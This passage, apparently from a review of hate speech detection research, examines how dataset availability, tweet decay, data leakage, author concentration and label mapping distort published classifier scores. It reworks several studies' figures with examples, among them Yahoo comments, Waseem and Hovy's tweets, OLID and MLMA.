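Vidgen and Derczynski turned their review into an online list, the *Hate Speech Dataset Catalogue*, which they maintain with colleagues. Anyone can propose an entry, but the dataset must be available for download, so the catalogue leaves out private data. By early 2025 it listed 124 papers with datasets in 25 languages, according to Wang and colleagues.

Its coverage is sparser after 2023, so Wang and colleagues added newer work from Google Scholar and arrived at 135 datasets in 36 languages. They also mention a 2024 review in which Yu and colleagues covered 492 datasets. The difference suggests that the total depends heavily on where a team looks and what it counts as a dataset.

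A survey's search method can also affect the trends it finds. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed datasets in eight languages and concluded that English was becoming less dominant. Wang and colleagues found that the English share had held steady, and suggest that the two teams' different search methods may explain the disagreement.

Some practices from 2020 persist in the newer count. Twitter, now X, is a source for 70 of the 135 datasets, and the creators of 73 used keywords to find posts. The labels have become more elaborate. In 54 datasets they form a hierarchy, in which annotators might, for example, first decide whether a post is abusive and then whom it targets. In 43 of those the first decision is a yes or no, so researchers can roughly compare the datasets if "yes" covers the same kinds of posts in each.

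Wang and colleagues found that 23 datasets came with no definition of hate speech, 71 used an earlier definition and 41 had a new one. Seventy-eight came with no information about who the annotators were, and 69 with no clear description of how label quality was checked. They also sorted the datasets by purpose, which they sometimes inferred from context, and classed 39 as meant to support automation or model development and only 20 as meant for benchmarking. Most of the field's test sets were thus by-products of other work, which may help explain why so few came with a fixed split.

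### Is the variety a fault?

Schmidt and Wiegand, Nunes and Fortuna, and Madukwe and colleagues all treat the lack of shared resources as a problem to fix. Wang and colleagues disagree, at least about definitions. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal type", a simplified concept that an observer builds to make sense of a complicated phenomenon and that necessarily stresses some features and leaves out others. A definition of hate speech that centres on slurs, for example, misses antisemitic conspiracy theories that use coded language. Definitions also become outdated, as when Meta and X changed their policies on transphobic speech. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single breakdown of hate speech can be complete, and that researchers should evaluate each dataset and classifier against its own purpose.

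Vidgen and Derczynski distinguish abuse of individuals from abuse of groups, and both from incivility. A school that wants to detect bullying between pupils has little use for a classifier's score on racist propaganda. A single benchmark for all abuse would also push researchers towards the kind of abuse its creators collected.

This is a good argument against one test set for the whole field, but not against a common test set for each harm. Classifiers meant to detect the same harm can be tested on the same examples, and a field that studies ten kinds of abuse could maintain ten benchmarks. Differences between harms also do not explain why studies divided the same Davidson tweets in three ways. And 71 of the 135 datasets use a definition that someone else had already written, so many creators evidently meant to study the same thing as an earlier team.

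Datasets that share a definition are not necessarily interchangeable. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that even datasets built for the same task can't be compared directly if their annotators apply the rules differently. Wang and colleagues want researchers to document the assumptions and value judgements behind their labels, which would help readers spot such cases, but by their count much of this documentation is missing.

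Researchers still disagree about what to do when definitions conflict. Madukwe and colleagues want researchers to use each term strictly and to stop merging offensive language with hate speech. Wang and colleagues would let each team keep its own concept and explain it. If teams do that, ranking two classifiers still requires running both on the same posts.

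## Datasets that were withheld or have decayed

To run two classifiers on the same posts, a researcher needs access to those posts. For many published studies, only the original team could ever obtain them, and other datasets have been losing posts since their release.

### The Yahoo comments

Two papers from Yahoo's research lab contain a rare direct comparison on private data. *Hate Speech Detection with Comment Embeddings* (Djuric, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) used 951,736 comments that 209,776 people had posted on Yahoo Finance over six months. Yahoo's staff had labelled 56,280 of them, or 5.9%, as hate speech. Djuric and colleagues turned each comment into a list of 200 numbers, so that comments with similar wording got similar lists. A classifier trained on these lists had an AUC of 0.8007, compared with 0.7889 for a simpler one that only counts how often each word occurs.

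A year later, Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues (2016), in *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content*, complained that the field had "no de facto testing set" and that nearly all earlier studies had used different evaluation data. They also worked at Yahoo, so they could test their classifier on the same 951,736 comments, again with five-fold cross-validation. It reached an AUC of 0.9055. A version that used only sequences of three to five characters, which can still match when someone disguises a swear word by changing a letter, reached 0.9037.

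Both teams used the same comments and measure, but the gap of 0.10 probably overstates the new method's advantage. When Nobata and colleagues built their own version of the earlier method, it scored 0.8521 rather than 0.8007, so about half of the gap may come from how each team prepared the text and trained its classifier. For example, Djuric and colleagues deleted special characters before training, which would have damaged some disguised swear words. Researchers outside Yahoo can't test this explanation because they can't run either classifier on the comments.

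Djuric and colleagues learned their comment embeddings from the whole dataset, including the comments they later tested on. This data leakage probably had a small effect, because that step didn't use the labels. Measuring the effect would require learning the embeddings from the training comments alone, which researchers without the data can't do.

Nobata and colleagues promised to release a test set of 2,000 comments through Webscope, Yahoo's programme for sharing data with researchers. Three trained raters had labelled each of several thousand comments from March and April 2015 as abusive or clean, with a kappa of 0.843. The team picked 1,000 comments of each kind for the test set, on which its classifier had an F1 of 0.826.

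Yahoo seems never to have released the data. A 2017 paper on Wikipedia comments listed the four open datasets its authors knew of, and Yahoo's was not among them. In 2020, Mishra and colleagues listed 13 public datasets, none of them from Yahoo, and Vidgen and Derczynski named the Nobata paper as a highly cited study whose data had not become public. As of 2026, no public page appears to offer the 2,000 comments. Yahoo may still have given copies to individual universities, which these lists would not record.

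The missing comments matter because the published scores are hard to reconcile. The classifier achieved an F1 of 0.826 on the small set and 0.783 on the large set of 951,736 comments, results that Nobata and colleagues call comparable. But if both scores are for the abusive class, the precision and recall figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 173 of the 1,000 clean comments in the small set (17%) and only about 13,000 of the 895,456 in the large one (1.5%).

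Perhaps the clean comments in the small set were harder to classify, or the raters were more lenient than the staff who labelled the large set. Nobata and colleagues print a few of the false alarms and call the raters' labels dubious. Someone with the data could read all 173 false alarms and judge which explanation fits better.

### An open corpus for contrast

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017) took its comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, whose full history anyone can download. At least ten crowd workers judged whether each of 115,737 comments contained a personal attack. The researchers had drawn 37,611 of the comments at random, and 0.9% of those were attacks. The other 78,126 came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those were attacks. Because the paper reports both rates, readers can see that the overall prevalence of 11.7% results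 from the sampling, and can use the 0.9% to project precision on ordinary Wikipedia traffic.

Wulczyn and colleagues released the comments, the human labels and the classifier. Vidgen and Derczynski report that other researchers later used the information about the crowd workers to study how labels vary with the annotators' backgrounds, which would not have been possible with a score alone.

The public Wikipedia data also supported a finding from Yahoo's private data, that character sequences work better than whole words. Wulczyn and colleagues could not reproduce Yahoo's numbers, and their best AUC of 0.966 does not show that their classifier was better than Yahoo's.

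Nobata and colleagues at Yahoo also tested how quickly a classifier goes out of date. They trained one on a large, older set of comments and retrained another as new comments arrived. By the end of the year-long test, the retrained classifier scored about five F1 points higher, although it had seen less data. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on Yahoo's data and can only look for the same effect on other sites.

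### Why owners withhold data

Wikipedia itself publishes the comments, so Wulczyn and colleagues avoided most of the obstacles that other teams face.

Vidgen and Derczynski point out that most researchers don't ask the people who wrote the posts for consent, and instead rely on the posts being public. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR make this practice legally riskier. A team can reduce the risk by removing usernames before sharing the text. Others can then check the labels and test other classifiers, but they can't see whether one person's posts are in both the training and test sets. This leakage matters when a few accounts wrote most of the abuse, as in Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

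Many platforms' terms forbid researchers to republish posts. Some researchers are unsure what the terms allow, and their universities may give them conflicting advice. If the terms let researchers share post IDs, outsiders can check labels and test classifiers, but only on posts that still exist.

Researchers may withhold a dataset because republishing abuse can hurt the people it targets, and extremists may use the material. Vidgen and Derczynski give the example of Jihadology, a website that collected extremist propaganda for researchers. British counter-terrorism officials tried to shut it down in 2019, and its operators moved the material to a secure area for approved researchers. They can still make every kind of check, but everyone else has to trust them, and a secure site is expensive to build.

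Companies have a commercial interest in withholding their moderation records, which show what their staff remove and what they miss. Jurgens and colleagues, quoted by Vidgen and Derczynski, say that platforms rarely share moderated content because of privacy, ethics and public relations. When the data is withheld, outsiders usually get only the scores, so they cannot relabel a sample, search for copies of test comments in the training set, or run a rival method.

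### Releasing identifiers without posts

For years, Twitter's rules stopped researchers from publishing large collections of tweets but let them publish the tweets' identification numbers. An ID-only release lists these numbers with a label next to each. In a process called rehydration, another team sends the numbers to Twitter's API, the interface through which programs request data from the platform, and receives every tweet that still exists. According to *The End of the Rehydration Era*, by Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues, Twitter was an exception in allowing even this much.

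The rule had an exception for small datasets. Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, quotes a clause that allowed exports of up to 50,000 tweets per user per day if the export was not automated. Waseem and Hovy's dataset of 16,907 tweets would apparently have fitted within that limit, but they released only identifiers and labels.

Waseem and Hovy's dataset shrank slowly at first. When *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) rebuilt it, about 4% to 5% of the hateful tweets were missing. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) recovered 16,202 tweets, and the class shares had hardly changed, with 12.0% racist compared with 11.7% originally. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) could find only about 10,000 tweets, though it mentions an earlier study that had found about 15,000. Only six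 of the 10,000 were racist, down from 1,939 in the 2019 paper.

The racist tweets all came from five accounts, so the loss of a few accounts could remove almost the whole class. After that loss, a team that rebuilt the dataset from the tweet identifiers could not test whether a classifier recognises racism, because the six remaining examples were too few.

### How quickly other collections shrank

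Zubiaga measured decay on a much larger scale. He collected 147 million tweets about 30 news events between 2012 and 2016, as people posted them, and requested them all again by their identifiers in May 2016. Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, checked which tweets from a 1% sample of Twitter the platform still returned in October 2021. He used the Internet Archive's copy of the sample, which keeps tweets that users or the platform later delete. Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Just Hate*, estimated the losses from their own labelled tweets about immigration. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate of the losses from a dataset of counterspeech (replies that argue against hateful posts).

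| Collection | When researchers checked | Share still available |
|---|---|---|
| 30 news events, 147 million tweets (Zubiaga) | weeks to four years after posting | 81% |
| Random tweets from 2020, 3.5 million (Elmas) | October 2021 | 61% |
| Tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory (Elmas) | October 2021 | 15% |
| Immigration, 40,136 tweets (Bianchi and colleagues) | one to two years after posting | about 75% |
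| Counterspeech (Vidgen and Derczynski) | within a year | under 40% |

How much of a dataset is lost depends on its topic as well as its age. Zubiaga's events included the Super Bowl and a European football championship, which give Twitter little reason to suspend people. In January 2021, by contrast, Twitter suspended 70,000 accounts for promoting QAnon.

Zubiaga found that the text of the surviving tweets was still representative of the original collections, although details such as follower counts were not. This is reassuring for a study of what people said about an election, since many tweets repeat each other. It is less reassuring for a test set, because a classifier's score depends on particular labelled posts, and a rare category may contain only a few dozen.

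### Why the losses change the scores

Vidgen and Derczynski expect abusive posts to disappear faster than harmless ones because platforms remove them, and openly abusive posts to disappear faster than subtle ones. Elmas's findings partly support this. Potentially harmful tweets survived much less often than tweets in general on uncontroversial topics, but at about the same rate on controversial ones. A likely reason for the similar rates is that account suspensions caused most of the losses, and a suspension removes a person's harmless tweets along with the abusive ones. Decay therefore does not always change the proportion of abusive posts in a dataset, as the early figures for Waseem and Hovy's tweets also suggest.

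Suppose a test set starts with 2,000 tweets, of which 250 are openly abusive, with slurs or threats, 150 are subtly abusive, and 1,600 are harmless. A classifier catches 90% of the open abuse and 40% of the subtle abuse, and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless tweets. Over two years, 60% of the openly abusive tweets disappear, along with 20% of the subtly abusive ones and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | At release | Two years later |
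|---|---|---|
| Openly abusive tweets | 250 | 100 |
| Subtly abusive tweets | 150 | 120 |
| Harmless tweets | 1,600 | 1,440 |
| Prevalence | 20% | 13% |
| Recall | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Precision | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| F1, abusive class | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The classifier and its error rates on each type of tweet are the same in both columns. If only the proportion of abusive tweets had changed, F1 would have fallen to 0.70. It fell further because more than half of the remaining abusive tweets are now the subtle kind that the classifier tends to miss.

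Suppose a second team builds a new classifier, rehydrates the dataset and reports an F1 of 0.70. The new classifier is better, since the old one would score only 0.64 on the same tweets. But readers who compare 0.70 with the published 0.75 will conclude that it is worse. Missing tweets can also raise the score. If the suspended accounts had posted many harmless tweets containing slurs, removing those tweets would reduce false alarms.

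Decay also affects competitions. Zubiaga lists shared tasks in which participants could not retrieve 9% to 15% of the tweets. Organisers usually score every team only on the tweets still available when the competition ends. This keeps the ranking fair for those teams, but a team that rehydrates the test set a year later will have fewer tweets.

Founta and colleagues instead tried to repair their dataset after many of its tweets became unavailable. According to their download page, *Public Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"*, they added a restricted file with the full text and label of about 100,000 tweets. To stay within Twitter's terms, they shuffled the file so that nobody can match a text to its identifier. This preserves the examples, but users can't look up a tweet's author or the conversation around it. They also report about 8,000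 repeated texts caused by retweets, which researchers need to remove before splitting the data to avoid leakage.

### After free access to Twitter ended

Rehydration depended on free access to the API. In early 2023, universities could still download unlimited tweets from Twitter's entire archive for free (Michigan Public, 2023). On 2 February, the company announced that it would end free access a week later (Hendrix, 2023, *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*). Later that year, Columbia Journalism Review reported that the new price for researchers was $100 a month for 10,000 tweets.

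At $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, retrieving the tweets for Waseem and Hovy's 16,907 identifiers would take two months and cost $200. Founta's 80,000 tweets would take eight months and cost $800, and Zubiaga's 147 million would take more than 1,200 years. These estimates assume that a team has one subscription and that the platform charges for every tweet it returns.

The change turned many ID-only datasets into something close to private data. Teams that downloaded the text before 2023 may still have it, but newcomers have to pay for whatever remains or ask an earlier team for a copy. Earlier teams' copies may also differ, depending on when each team downloaded the tweets.

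New datasets became more expensive too. At $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, and if 1% of tweets are abusive, a random sample would yield about 100 abusive tweets a month, so collecting 1,000 would take ten months and cost $1,000. A keyword search finds abuse far more cheaply but produces the skewed samples described earlier. Twitter had been a source for more than half of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Reddit and TikTok also tightened access or raised prices in 2023.

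X (formerly Twitter) relaxed a rule in August 2023 to let academics distribute unlimited numbers of tweets for non-commercial research, according to Times Higher Education's *Restrictions on social media data harming research, says paper*. The permission may cover only tweet identifiers, since the researchers quoted in the article object that they still cannot access the raw data. They also criticise a ban on inferring individuals' health, politics or demographics, which could make it harder to test whether a classifier wrongly flags some groups of users more than others.

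X may have changed its prices and rules since then, and it is unclear what a team building a test set would have to pay in 2026. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks. These data could help a team measure how much abuse a platform carries, but the team could not simply publish the posts as a test set.

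## Experiments that re-ran published classifiers

When a team publishes both its data and its code, other researchers can rerun the experiment, trace where the score came from, and try the classifier on different posts. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, did this with the two classifiers that had the highest published scores on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Badjatiya and colleagues (2017) had reported an F1 of 93 out of 100, and Agrawal and Awekar (2018) had reported 94. Earlier neural networks had reached about 80.

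Arango and colleagues at first planned only to confirm these results and then test the classifiers on other datasets. They reproduced both results, with macro F1 scores of 93.1 and 94.5. But when they read the code, they found that both experiments had used information from the test tweets during training.

### Two leaks

The Badjatiya classifier works in two stages. In the first, a neural network learns to label tweets as racist, sexist or neither, and in doing so assigns each word a list of 200 numbers, called an embedding. The second stage averages the embeddings of the words in each tweet and trains a set of decision trees on the averages. Badjatiya and colleagues cross-validated only the second stage, after training the first on every labelled tweet, including those later used for testing.

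Suppose a rare word occurs in only one tweet, which is racist and ends up in the test set. During the first stage, the network would have moved that word's embedding closer to those of other words in racist tweets, which would help the decision trees recognise the tweet. Djuric and colleagues at Yahoo also learned embeddings from their test comments, but without using the labels. The Badjatiya leak is more serious because the embeddings carried information from the test labels.

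Arango and colleagues learned the embeddings from the training tweets alone and left everything else unchanged. Macro F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1. F1 fell by 8 points for harmless tweets, 24 for racist tweets and 28 for sexist ones. The corrected classifier caught 48% of the sexist tweets, down from 88%.

Test data leaked into Agrawal and Awekar's training set through oversampling, which means repeating examples of a rare class so that the classifier sees more of them. They tripled the hateful tweets before dividing the data into training and test sets, so copies of one tweet could end up in both. When Arango and colleagues split the data first and oversampled only the training set, macro F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

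Tripling the hateful tweets before the split had also raised their share of the test set from 32% to 59%. If the leaky classifier's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, returning to 32% would lower macro F1 by roughly two points. The other 13 or so points come from the copied tweets.

The corrected scores are close to the roughly 80 that earlier neural networks had reached, so most of the apparent progress on this dataset came from the leaks. Arango and colleagues kept the original settings, so tuning might raise the corrected scores a little.

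### How many test tweets had a copy in training

Arango and colleagues also estimated how much the oversampling leak could help a classifier. They assumed three copies of each hateful tweet and a random split that puts 15% of the data in the test set. The chance that a tweet has copies in both sets is 1 minus the chance that all three copies land in training, minus the chance that all three land in the test set:

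1 − 0.85³ − 0.15³ ≈ 0.38.

They then imagined a trivial classifier that flags a test tweet only if the training set contains an identical one. Assuming a recall of 38%, they calculated a macro F1 of 66 for this classifier.

The appendix to their paper correctly derives the 38% as a share of all hateful tweets. But recall is a share of the hateful tweets in the test set, and most hateful tweets have no copy there. The table shows, in rounded figures, how the split distributes 1,000 hateful tweets, or 3,000 copies.

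| Copies of the tweet in the test set | Tweets | Copies in the test set | Of these, copies with a twin in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 614 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 325 | 325 | 325 |
| Two | 57 | 115 | 115 |
| Three | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 440 |

The trivial classifier catches 440 of the 450 hateful copies, a recall of 98%. A shorter calculation gives the same result, because a test copy has no duplicate in the training set only if both of the other copies are also in the test set, which has a probability of 0.15², or about 2%. The classifier has no false positives, so its macro F1 is about 99, not 66. In ten-fold cross-validation, which Arango and colleagues used for their own runs, the test share is 10% and the recall rises to 99%.

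The leak was therefore much larger than their estimate, and the real experiment's results fit the higher figure better. With the leak, Agrawal and Awekar's classifier caught 96% of the racist tweets and 97% of the sexist ones. Without the leak, it caught 81% and 77%.

### Two accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets

Correcting the leaks did not solve a second problem, which lies in the dataset itself. Arango and colleagues retrieved 14,949 of Waseem and Hovy's tweets in late 2018 and found that two accounts had written 65% of the hateful ones.

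The reported shares vary between sources and even within one paper. Arango and colleagues attribute 40% of the sexist tweets to the most prolific user in one passage and 44% in another. For racist tweets, they give the top user's share as "more than 90%" and as 96%. Wiegand and colleagues, who had a larger copy of the dataset, attribute 99% of the racist tweets to one account and more than 70% of the sexist tweets to two. In their copy, one account wrote 1,915 racist tweets and the next four wrote 15 between them. Arango and colleagues counted eight users who wrote racist tweets.

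A classifier can exploit this pattern without seeing usernames. Wiegand and colleagues point out that if one person wrote nearly all the examples of a class, the classifier may learn that person's style and favourite topics instead of what makes a tweet racist. Two other research teams had given their classifiers information about authors and reported good results, but they had tested only on this dataset.

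To show how much a tweet's author reveals about its label, Arango and colleagues considered a rule that labels every tweet from one account sexist, every tweet from another racist, and all other tweets harmless. They reported a micro and macro F1 of 87 for this rule. The shares they published give a micro F1 of 87 or 88, but a macro F1 between 81 and 84, because the rule misses more than half of the sexist tweets. Even so, the rule, which ignores the words of the tweets, scores higher than both corrected classifiers (73.1 and 79.6).

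Arango and colleagues then split the tweets so that no author was in both the training and the test set. They made three such splits, merged racism and sexism into one hateful class, and averaged the results. Macro F1 fell to 43.9 for the Badjatiya classifier and 34.9 for Agrawal and Awekar's. A program that never flagged anything would have averaged about 32 on the same test sets.

These two scores probably understate what the methods could achieve with better data. In one of the three divisions, all the hateful training tweets came from the three most prolific accounts, and few classifiers could learn to recognize hate speech in general from three people's tweets. The experiment is a better test of the dataset than of the classifiers. At least seven published studies had trained and tested on the same authors.

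Arango and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by keeping at most 250 tweets per author in each class and adding hateful tweets from the Davidson data. The new dataset had 7,006 tweets, of which 2,920 were hateful. When no author appeared in both the training and test sets, the two macro F1 scores were 78.4 and 75.8. Part of that recovery may come from another shortcut, because every tweet added from the Davidson data was hateful, and a classifier could do well by recognising tweets from that collection.

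### Testing on another team's data

Cross-dataset evaluation means training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another, so that quirks of the first dataset no longer help it. Arango and colleagues trained both classifiers on all of Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested them on 9,000 tweets from HatEval, a collection about women and immigrants. Each caught only about 13% of the hateful tweets. F1 for the hateful class was 21.1 for the Badjatiya classifier and 21.6 for Agrawal and Awekar's.

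After training on the repaired dataset, the two classifiers scored 52.8 and 62.3, which Arango and colleagues present as evidence that a better spread of authors helps. However, 42% of the HatEval tweets are hateful, so flagging every tweet would score 59. The retrained classifiers also flagged 58% and 68% of harmless tweets, up from 4% and 7% before.

Macro recall, which is 50 for random guessing, shows how much of the gain is real. It fell from 54.2 to 53.4 for the Badjatiya classifier and rose from 53.3 to 59.9 for Agrawal and Awekar's. The repair modestly improved Agrawal and Awekar's classifier but mostly made the Badjatiya classifier flag more tweets.

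Other teams had already found that classifiers transfer poorly. Karan and Šnajder (2018), in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, trained simple classifiers on nine datasets and found that they failed on datasets they had not been trained on. Adding a larger dataset to a smaller one often helped, but the classifier still needed some examples from the dataset it would be tested on.

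In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues trained four published classifier designs, from logistic regression on character sequences to neural networks, on each of four datasets: Wikipedia comments, the Davidson tweets, Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims. The four designs scored within 7 points of each other on any one dataset, but the same design's score varied by as much as 23 points between datasets. When each team reports a new design on its own data, most of the difference between the published scores may therefore come from the data.

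Macro F1 scores fell from between 70 and 86 to between 11 and 51 when the classifiers were tested on the datasets they had not been trained on. The lowest scores came from classifiers trained on tweets and tested on Wikipedia comments. When 11.7% of comments are harmful, a program that flags nothing has a macro F1 of 47 and one that flags everything has 11, so a score of 11 means the classifier flagged nearly every harmless comment. One possible reason is length, since the Wikipedia comments averaged 84 words and the tweets 20.

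### Some datasets transfer much better than others

Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, repeated the experiment with BERT on four Twitter datasets. One of these was OLID, which has 14,100 tweets and uses "offensive" and "not offensive" as its main labels. The table gives macro F1, with training sets in rows and test sets in columns.

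| Trained on | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 87.6 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Davidson | 69.3 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Founta | 60.5 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 74.5 |
| OLID | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | 77.4 |

The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets lost up to 35 points on other data. The one trained on OLID gained 14 points when tested on Founta's tweets and came within two points of the classifier trained on those tweets. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the two collections contain similar tweets, since a search of Founta's data for OLID's search terms found about 6,600 matches. Founta's tweets are also easier to classify, because about three-quarters of the abusive ones contain a word from an abuse lexicon.

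The Waseem and Hovy row describes different data from what Arango and colleagues used. By the time Swamy and colleagues downloaded the dataset, so many tweets had disappeared that only 17 racist ones remained, and their classifier learned almost entirely from sexist tweets.

Wiegand and colleagues also found groups of compatible datasets. The creators of three of their six datasets had taken roughly random samples and boosted the share of abuse. Classifiers trained on one of these three and tested on another had macro F1 scores between 70 and 86. Classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored between 53 and 62 on the other five datasets, compared with 80.5 on the dataset they were trained on.

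Researchers have not settled which properties of a training set make a classifier transfer well. Swamy and colleagues concluded that a larger share of abusive posts helps, because classifiers trained on Davidson's mostly abusive tweets did well on other datasets. But in the experiments by Wiegand and colleagues, two of the datasets with the least abuse transferred best. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, reviewed about a dozen of these studies and found this conflict unresolved. They warn against drawing firm conclusions about which classifiers generalise best, because the studies use different datasets and few compare several classifiers on the same data.

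The largest experiment in Yin and Zubiaga's review is Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner's *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models* (2021). They standardised the labels of nine public English datasets, trained 1,698 classifiers of four types, and used another statistical model to find what predicts success on other data. Classifiers that did poorly on their own dataset did not do well elsewhere. Training on broad categories such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" transferred better than training on "hate speech", and the share of unfamiliar words in the new dataset also mattered. According to Yin and Zubiaga, Fortuna and colleagues could not confirm that the share of abusive posts had an effect.

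### How much of a drop comes from label mapping

These experiments all depend on a label mapping, the rule that translates one dataset's categories into another's. A classifier trained to output "racist", "sexist" or "neither" cannot be scored on a tweet labelled "offensive" until someone decides how the labels correspond. Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Towards multidomain and multilingual abusive language detection*, found that most studies merge all the abusive categories into one and contrast it with everything else.

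The Davidson dataset has 1,430 tweets labelled hate speech, 19,190 labelled offensive and 4,163 labelled neither. Swamy and colleagues ran their OLID classifier on all of them and report that it flagged 84.1% of the hate speech, 86.9% of the offensive tweets and 30.6% of the rest. These figures are enough to calculate how much the classifier's macro F1 changes when the three labels are mapped differently to "should be flagged" and "should not be flagged".

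| Counted as abusive | Counted as not abusive | Prevalence | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and offensive | Neither | 83.2% | 74 |
| Hate speech | Neither (offensive tweets deleted) | 25.6% | 70 |
| Hate speech | Offensive and neither | 5.8% | 24 |

The classifier scored 77.4 on its own test set. Its score on the Davidson tweets is therefore 3, 7 or 53 points lower, depending on the mapping. Swamy and colleagues used the mapping in the first row, and Gröndahl and colleagues used the one in the last. Gröndahl and colleagues found that most of their classifiers labelled between 60% and 77% of Davidson's offensive tweets as hateful. They could treat this as an error only because Davidson's dataset, unlike the others, separates offensive tweets from hateful ones.

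Published studies still use different mappings for the same data. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), a study of how to adapt classifiers to new datasets, counts a Davidson tweet as hateful if most annotators called it hate speech, or if most called it offensive and at least one called it hate speech. Tweets in the second group make up 69.8% of the examples it counts as hateful. The study deletes the other offensive tweets. For HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, it keeps every post without a majority for hate speech and counts it as not hateful.

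Label mapping can also distort an explanation of why a score fell. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained multilingual BERT on OLID and tested it on MLMA, a hate speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. Macro F1 was 79.5 on OLID and 43.1 on the English part of MLMA. Because both test sets were in English, they attributed the 36-point drop to the change of dataset, mainly to differences in annotation standards.

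MLMA's annotators could choose several labels for one tweet, such as "offensive", "disrespectful" or "fearful". Ren and colleagues counted a tweet as not offensive only if its sole label was "normal", which put 88.2% of the English test tweets in the offensive class, compared with about a third in OLID.

The classifier caught 67.9% of OLID's offensive tweets. If about a third of OLID's test tweets are offensive, its macro F1 of 79.5 there implies a false-positive rate of about 10%. With the same two rates on MLMA, where 88.2% of tweets are offensive, its macro F1 would be about 61. The change in prevalence alone could therefore account for about half of the 36-point drop. The rest must come from differences in the tweets and their labels. Flagging every MLMA tweet would have scored 47, more than the classifier did.

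Label mapping does not explain every failure. Arango and colleagues merged racism and sexism into one hateful class, a reasonable match for HatEval's focus on women and immigrants, but their classifiers still missed about 87% of HatEval's hateful tweets. HatEval's definition of hate speech may differ from Waseem and Hovy's, but the narrow range of authors and topics in the training data is a more likely cause of so many misses.

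### Merging datasets

*Data Integration for Toxic Comment Classification* (Risch, Schmidt and Krestel, 2021) presents software that merges incompatible datasets. It downloads 43 datasets in 13 languages and converts them to a single format. The datasets had 162 distinct labels, and 126 remained after the team combined those with the same meaning. Datasets rarely shared the same set of labels unless the same researchers had made them. Users can edit how the labels are mapped, and the team also supplies a mapping that reduces them all to "toxic" (293,844 comments) and "non-toxic" (519,076).

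The two-way mapping puts five labels, including "none", "normal" and "positive", in the non-toxic class and nearly everything else in the toxic class. Taken literally, it would count the spam in Founta's dataset as toxic, whereas Swamy and colleagues counted it as not abusive. The list of datasets also includes two Wikipedia sets from Wulczyn and colleagues, one labelled for personal attacks and one for aggression. Each has 115,900 comments, and they appear to be the same comments. A researcher who merged all the datasets and then split them at random would put many of the same comments in both the training and test sets, much as Agrawal and Awekar did with their tripled tweets.

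Merged data can still make a classifier more useful. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) combined existing hate-speech datasets, mainly from Twitter, trained language models on them, and released the best models. Its tests include a new dataset built independently of the others, which is a stronger check than a test set taken from the merged data.

### Newer models

The experiments up to 2021 used classifiers that are small by current standards. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) suggests that larger language models have reduced the problem. The study adapted large text-embedding models to detect implicit hate speech, which avoids open slurs. Its best gain over earlier methods was 1.1 points when the training and test posts came from the same dataset, and 20.35 points when they came from different ones.

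The study also tried a method that needs less compute, which leaves the largest model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its embeddings. This lowered scores by less than 2 points within a dataset but by up to 7 points across datasets. A reader who saw only the within-dataset scores would conclude that the new models were barely better than the old ones, and that the method using less compute was almost as good as the one using more.

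Newer classifiers' scores still depend on the test set. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained a classifier on hate speech written by a language model and tested it on benchmarks that divide hate speech from offensive language in different ways. Its F1 was 70.9 on HateXplain and 89.8 on HateBenchSet. *PersonaHate* describes this performance as relatively stable, but the 19-point gap is far larger than the differences researchers usually claim as improvements. For Bengali, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that models with good benchmark scores did much worse on implicit hate speech that used sarcasm or emojis.

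Training a classifier further on a new dataset can also make it worse on the original one. When Ren and colleagues trained their OLID classifier further on 500 labelled English tweets from MLMA, its macro F1 on MLMA rose from 43.1 to 51.0, but its average score on OLID fell from 79.5 to 43.5, with individual runs scoring 37.1, 68.6 and 24.8. Mixing some of the original OLID tweets into the new training data reduced the drop on OLID to about 4 points.

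### What public code and data revealed

Arango and colleagues say that the mistakes were not apparent from the written descriptions of the methods. To find the oversampling leak, they had to read the published code, where one function copies the tweets before splitting them. Because the data was also available, they could correct the order, rerun everything and measure the effect. Outsiders cannot do any of this for the Yahoo comments.

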